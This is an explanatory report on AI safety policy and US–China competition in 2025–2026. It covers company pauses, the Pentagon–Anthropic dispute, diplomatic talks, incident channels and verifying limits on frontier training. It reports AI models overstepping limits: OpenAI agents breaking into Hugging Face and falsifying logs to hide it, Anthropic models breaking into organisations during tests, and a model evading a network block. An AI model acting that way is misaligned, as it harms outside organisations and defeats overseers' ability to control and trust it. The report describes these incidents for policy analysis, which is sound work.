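The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its deployment or development until the risk is lower. The dangers covered include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and loss of control over AI research. The framework makes no exception for competition with American companies.

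The laboratory applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory tested these models against published limits, which few Chinese developers have done. But the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, whose models are more widely used than the laboratory's own.

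There is little evidence that rivalry made Chinese companies weaken their promises, mainly because most of them had never promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Competition may have discouraged them from making that promise. They may also have seen little need for it while their models were behind the American ones, or have expected the government to decide what was too dangerous.

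### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The American government has put direct pressure on a company to drop its limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree. (Anthropic published its new scaling policy that day, but the policy doesn't contain these limits.)

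Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might help a foreign adversary sabotage American systems. The declaration threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the government.

Anthropic sued, winning an early ruling in one court and losing one in another. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend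 it while considering the case. The court gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

China was part of the government's argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News during the dispute that the military had to prepare for what China was doing. He also objected to letting a private company decide how the armed forces defend the country, an objection the Pentagon could have made without any foreign rival. The case therefore supports the second claim, but it is weak evidence about how fast companies develop models or how carefully they test them, because it concerns the use of finished models.

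Within hours of Trump's order, Anthropic's American competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "lawful use" wording but maintained that its contract also protected against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic also gained from the publicity, which made Claude the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

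### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always push companies towards less safety. In 2026, two of the leading developers slowed down voluntarily, OpenAI more than once.

| When | What slowed down | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | A breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking |
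| August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's strongest models, for 11 days | A model in training got around a network block |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be in isolated tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as background to the August slowdown. The April 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for Critical models, so in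 this case a written commitment seems to have held under competition.

OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its frontier research from keeping its safety commitment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes the company moving resources towards safety.

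The second pause came after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the pause and adds that OpenAI later built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

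Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow releases.

The leading laboratories may have paused out of self-interest, fearing lawsuits or regulation more than losing a few weeks. The incidents had already harmed outsiders, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes growing scrutiny of the laboratories. The August pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing the first Astra model six days later. Outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped.

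Even so, two direct competitors stopped valuable work without an agreement, and neither cited China. Anthropic paused some training just months after dropping its formal pledge to pause. It was more cautious than its policy required, so the wording of a policy doesn't reliably predict what a company will do after a serious incident.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's push to go faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident, and took first place in Artificial Analysis's comparison with it. Anthropic must have built the model before the pause, but the absence of GPT-6.1 Astra probably made first place easier to keep.

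No Chinese developer visibly gained after OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work, and Kimi K3 fell to ninth place in the same comparison. The two OpenAI training pauses of known length totaled 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead over China. A benefit to Chinese developers could still appear later, because training delays take time to affect releases.

### Proposals to slow down together

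A company that pauses alone can't stop its competitors from continuing. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman promised to keep working on safety independently but called for common industry standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

Amodei had been moving towards a similar position. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they were not keeping up with AI. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed slowing AI down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. His plan had three steps:

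1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company.
2. The companies coordinate the pace of development.
3. Governments cooperate internationally, including with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it. The second step needs the cooperation of other companies but not of the Chinese government. It can last only as long as the American lead, which Amodei wants to extend through chip controls. The third step could slow development for longer. Amodei is therefore offering to cooperate with China while also trying to keep it behind.

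Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh note in the introduction to their model of pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools for pacing AI. This is a more modest request than an immediate pause, and it reflects the fact that nobody can yet verify an agreement properly. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

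Some critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies. Those companies would benefit from rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow, or from a speed limit that kept newcomers from catching up, so there is good reason to look closely at who sets the pace and whom the rules cover. The objection is weaker against the first step, placing evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because that costs startups nothing. The second step probably needs help from the government, because American companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law.

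Other critics, including Trump, object that China would overtake the United States. This objection is strong against a long American slowdown that China doesn't join, but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks. It doesn't apply to outside evaluation unless the evaluation delays development by months.

The government's response was much weaker than Amodei had asked for. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company signed it. The companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties for breaking that commitment and no limit on speed. The Associated Press reported that the accord includes an external auditor and a board committee.

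Audits may improve safety without slowing anyone down, but in Gan's model this reduces risk much less than limiting speed does. If every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the model's chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower it to 4 percent. The accord could still make such a rule easier to introduce later, because auditors who already have access to the companies could also check how fast each was developing AI.

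## The record of US–China talks on AI

Amodei's third step, cooperation between governments, could build on some earlier diplomacy. Since 2023, American and Chinese officials have signed several of the same declarations on AI, left others unsigned, and held bilateral talks.

A state may refuse a rule for reasons unrelated to its rival, so a missing signature is not always a defection. Compliance can also be misleading. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. States don't cheat on such shallow agreements because they would gain nothing by it.

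| Occasion | United States | China | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Studying the risks of frontier models |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Attended | Attended | Talks only, no joint text |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI |
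| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Responsible military use of AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Reported an agreement | Reported a broader appeal by Xi | Human control |

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments, which included the United States but not China, agreed with AI companies on testing models before release. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the group's members like-minded, so Britain may have chosen to leave China out.

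Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign its statement. In November 2024, the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes that did not include China.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold separate talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans, led by Tarun Chhabra (who later joined Anthropic) and Seth Center, raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions, which Washington had already said it would not negotiate. The two sides discussed a second round later that year but had not held one when Biden left office.

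In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment. It probably required little change from either side, since the United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022, and there is no public sign that China planned to let a machine decide. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep full control of the launch order and still give it because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles. Neither side offered a way to check the promise, and China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

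The American refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration looks more like defection. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration, while Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. But the declaration set no limit on frontier models, so refusing to sign gave the United States no speed advantage over China. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

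A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a summit declaration built on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### The United Nations and military AI

The United States and China at first supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among its co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding. But in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing a new UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 countries, including China, voted in favour.

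China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. American membership was therefore unlikely from the start. The organization would give Beijing more say over AI standards, and Li did not propose a limit on frontier development, so Washington's cool response doesn't show how it would react if China offered such a limit.

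Military AI provides better evidence for the third claim. Both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint and China did not. China also has not joined a separate American declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have joined. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they saw the need for restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves while their adversaries stayed free. However, he was speaking about governments in general, and the A Coruña text was not binding either.

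### Two accounts of September

The first Trump–Xi summit of 2026, in Beijing in May, led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Straits Times lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings, but most of the known detail comes from the September one.

Officials prepared the AI agreement during trade talks on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they were the first only of Trump's presidency, since the Geneva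 talks took place earlier.

After the summit the two governments described the result differently.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Beijing valued Washington's use of it |
| Purpose | To discuss risks and benefits | To continue talking and prevent misuse and abuse |
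| Incident channel | Yes | Yes |

The difference in names could matter, because a channel limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would have nothing to report today. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, so the channel should cover ordinary systems too, but the two governments would need to put this in writing.

Their descriptions of the purpose also differ. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi also urged Trump to keep AI under human control, so he seems to have been concerned about AI doing harm that nobody asked for, as well as people misusing it to plan an attack, for example. Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

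The incident channel is the most certain result, because both governments confirmed it. CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he also gave two narrower versions: that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

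These versions differ in what they would allow. A drone's choice to attack a single truck is a military decision, but few people would call the attack a major operation. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision but may not control any of them. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

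China's account of the meeting is broader and does not mention weapons. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes Xi as saying the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a similar version from the state news agency Xinhua. In this account Xi urged these steps, whereas Bessent described an agreement both leaders had accepted. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

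The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent may have accurately reported a conversation that China summarised more vaguely. But an unwritten promise is weaker than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, which appeared in both governments' accounts. Such a promise would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand earlier in the year for AI contracts without Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

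The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the summit, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI in his speech in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as opposites. Yet on 20 November Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

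Trump said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told the *Global Times* that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Although the newspaper is state-run, his description fits what American officials say.

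It is unclear whether the dialogue that the White House had promised by November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. The leaders discussed AI there, but accounts from Reuters, NPR and *The Straits Times* describe no separate session in which officials exchanged testing methods or set up the incident channel. In a separate declaration with Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, though the *Global Times* immediately added that three-way nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller.

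The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Their known agenda is mostly trade, including tariff cuts and the truce that expires in January. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. If talks on the truce collapse, the AI dialogue could suffer too, because Bessent handles both.

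### What the incident channel lacks

The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents but have not said publicly what counts as one. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research, and thinks anything that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

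The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July would clearly meet Triolo's threshold, but it might not meet Chan's, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was limited. A low threshold could fill the channel with minor reports, while a high one would exclude the early warnings that the other country could learn most from.

Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten death or serious injury, but the reports go to the state's emergency office. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents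 within an hour. That rule covers network failures and attacks, so it might not apply to a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory.

The companies themselves may not know when their systems are responsible for an attack. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even a perfect reporting law would not have enabled the American government to tell Beijing during that week whose system was responsible.

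Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes or new regulators. They would have to judge within hours whether a report from the other side described an accident, an attack or a cover story. CAISI could do some of this work for the United States, though its tests of Chinese models might make Beijing reluctant to send it sensitive details. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information, since a frank report about an accident can reveal what an unreleased model can do.

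A communication channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had military channels at the time, but Beijing used its refusal to talk to show its anger. An AI channel run by engineers might avoid this problem if leaders agreed in advance to keep it open during political disputes.

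### Defection or shallow cooperation?

There is no public evidence that either government has broken a joint promise on AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because neither side could check whether the other kept its promises, and the promises required little beyond what each government would have done anyway, which is what Downs and his colleagues meant by a shallow agreement.

The reasons for the refusals are more mixed. The refusals on military AI are the most likely cases of defection, since a country that accepted limits on its weapons could lose ground to one that didn't. Trump's general dislike of international bodies could explain the American refusals in Paris and at the United Nations at least as well as defection does. In 2025 he also announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for reasons that had little to do with competition in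 AI. China has competed over who writes the rules rather than rejecting rules altogether. It has tended to avoid texts drafted by the United States and its allies while supporting the UN, where many members are friendly to it.

The change of American president also affected the talks. Biden's officials signed declarations that Trump's would probably have rejected, but Trump, who talks more about winning, agreed to an incident channel that Biden never obtained. The level of rivalry between the two countries can't explain both decisions.

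Rivalry has probably affected the depth of agreements more than their number. Bessent told CNBC that the promise about humans in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that competition would not affect it, according to AsiaOne. A limit on frontier training would affect competition directly, and neither government is known to have proposed one to the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reports. But rivalry isn't the only reason the agreements are shallow, since the Trump administration could hardly offer China a limit that it wouldn't impose on American companies.

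Shallow agreements may still be useful. McGuire thinks talking could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Such conversations would help much more if the rivalry is a stag hunt than if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

### What a stronger agreement would have to verify

If the US and China agreed to train no model above a certain size, each would have to convince the other that it was not training one in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Barnett and Scher, 2026) describes how they might do this. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, which wants an international halt, but they are frank about the difficulties.

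| What to verify | Main method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track them from the factory and gather them in known places | Smuggled chips and secret military sites |
| Data centres | Inspectors and monitoring devices on the chips | Tampering, or fear of it |
| Training runs | A cap on the computing power used for each | Better algorithms and training spread over small sites |
| Research | Interviews, auditors, code reviews and whistleblowers | Small experiments are almost impossible to detect |

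New chips are easier to track than those already sold, especially smuggled ones. Barnett points out that a country that has registered all its chips must still convince its rival that it has no others. Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspection, because their military purpose would make each side want to exempt its own and distrust an exemption for the other's.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to tell whether data centres are using them for training or ordinary use, without reading every customer's data. Monitoring devices might do this, but a government that feared its rival had tampered with them would ask for more intrusive checks. As a last resort, each country could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be convincing, but both countries would lose income from existing AI services, which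 an agreement covering only training could let them keep.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 11,000 at the slower rate, or 28 at the faster rate, few enough to fit in one room. A cap on training runs would therefore have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. As in Gan's model of agreements, monitoring gets more expensive the longer the agreement lasts. A cheat could also spread one training run over many small data centres. Limiting the memory allowed at unmonitored sites would make this harder, but engineers are working on ways to train models over slow connections.

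Stopping a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterwards. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. The trained parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. An agreement signed after such a model existed would have to include monitoring of how people use chips as well as how they train models.

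Because better algorithms weaken a cap on computing power, a lasting agreement might have to restrict some research too. Scher lists 28 possible measures, from polygraph tests to full-time auditors inside AI companies. He cites an analysis finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

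Anyone who cheated on a ban would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and testing them there takes enough chips to attract attention. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so intelligence agencies could notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret project. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. If AI systems take over the research, tracking researchers will no longer expose secret projects, because a government can hide copies of a model far more easily than people.

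Several of these measures have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, much as Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests that an AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. China would probably regard that offer as an invitation to defect, and the United States might view a Chinese offer to OpenAI engineers the same way.

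The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest, giving members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. An AI agreement with the same rule would depend on the United States or China being willing to make the first accusation, knowing that the other could soon demand to inspect its laboratories in return.
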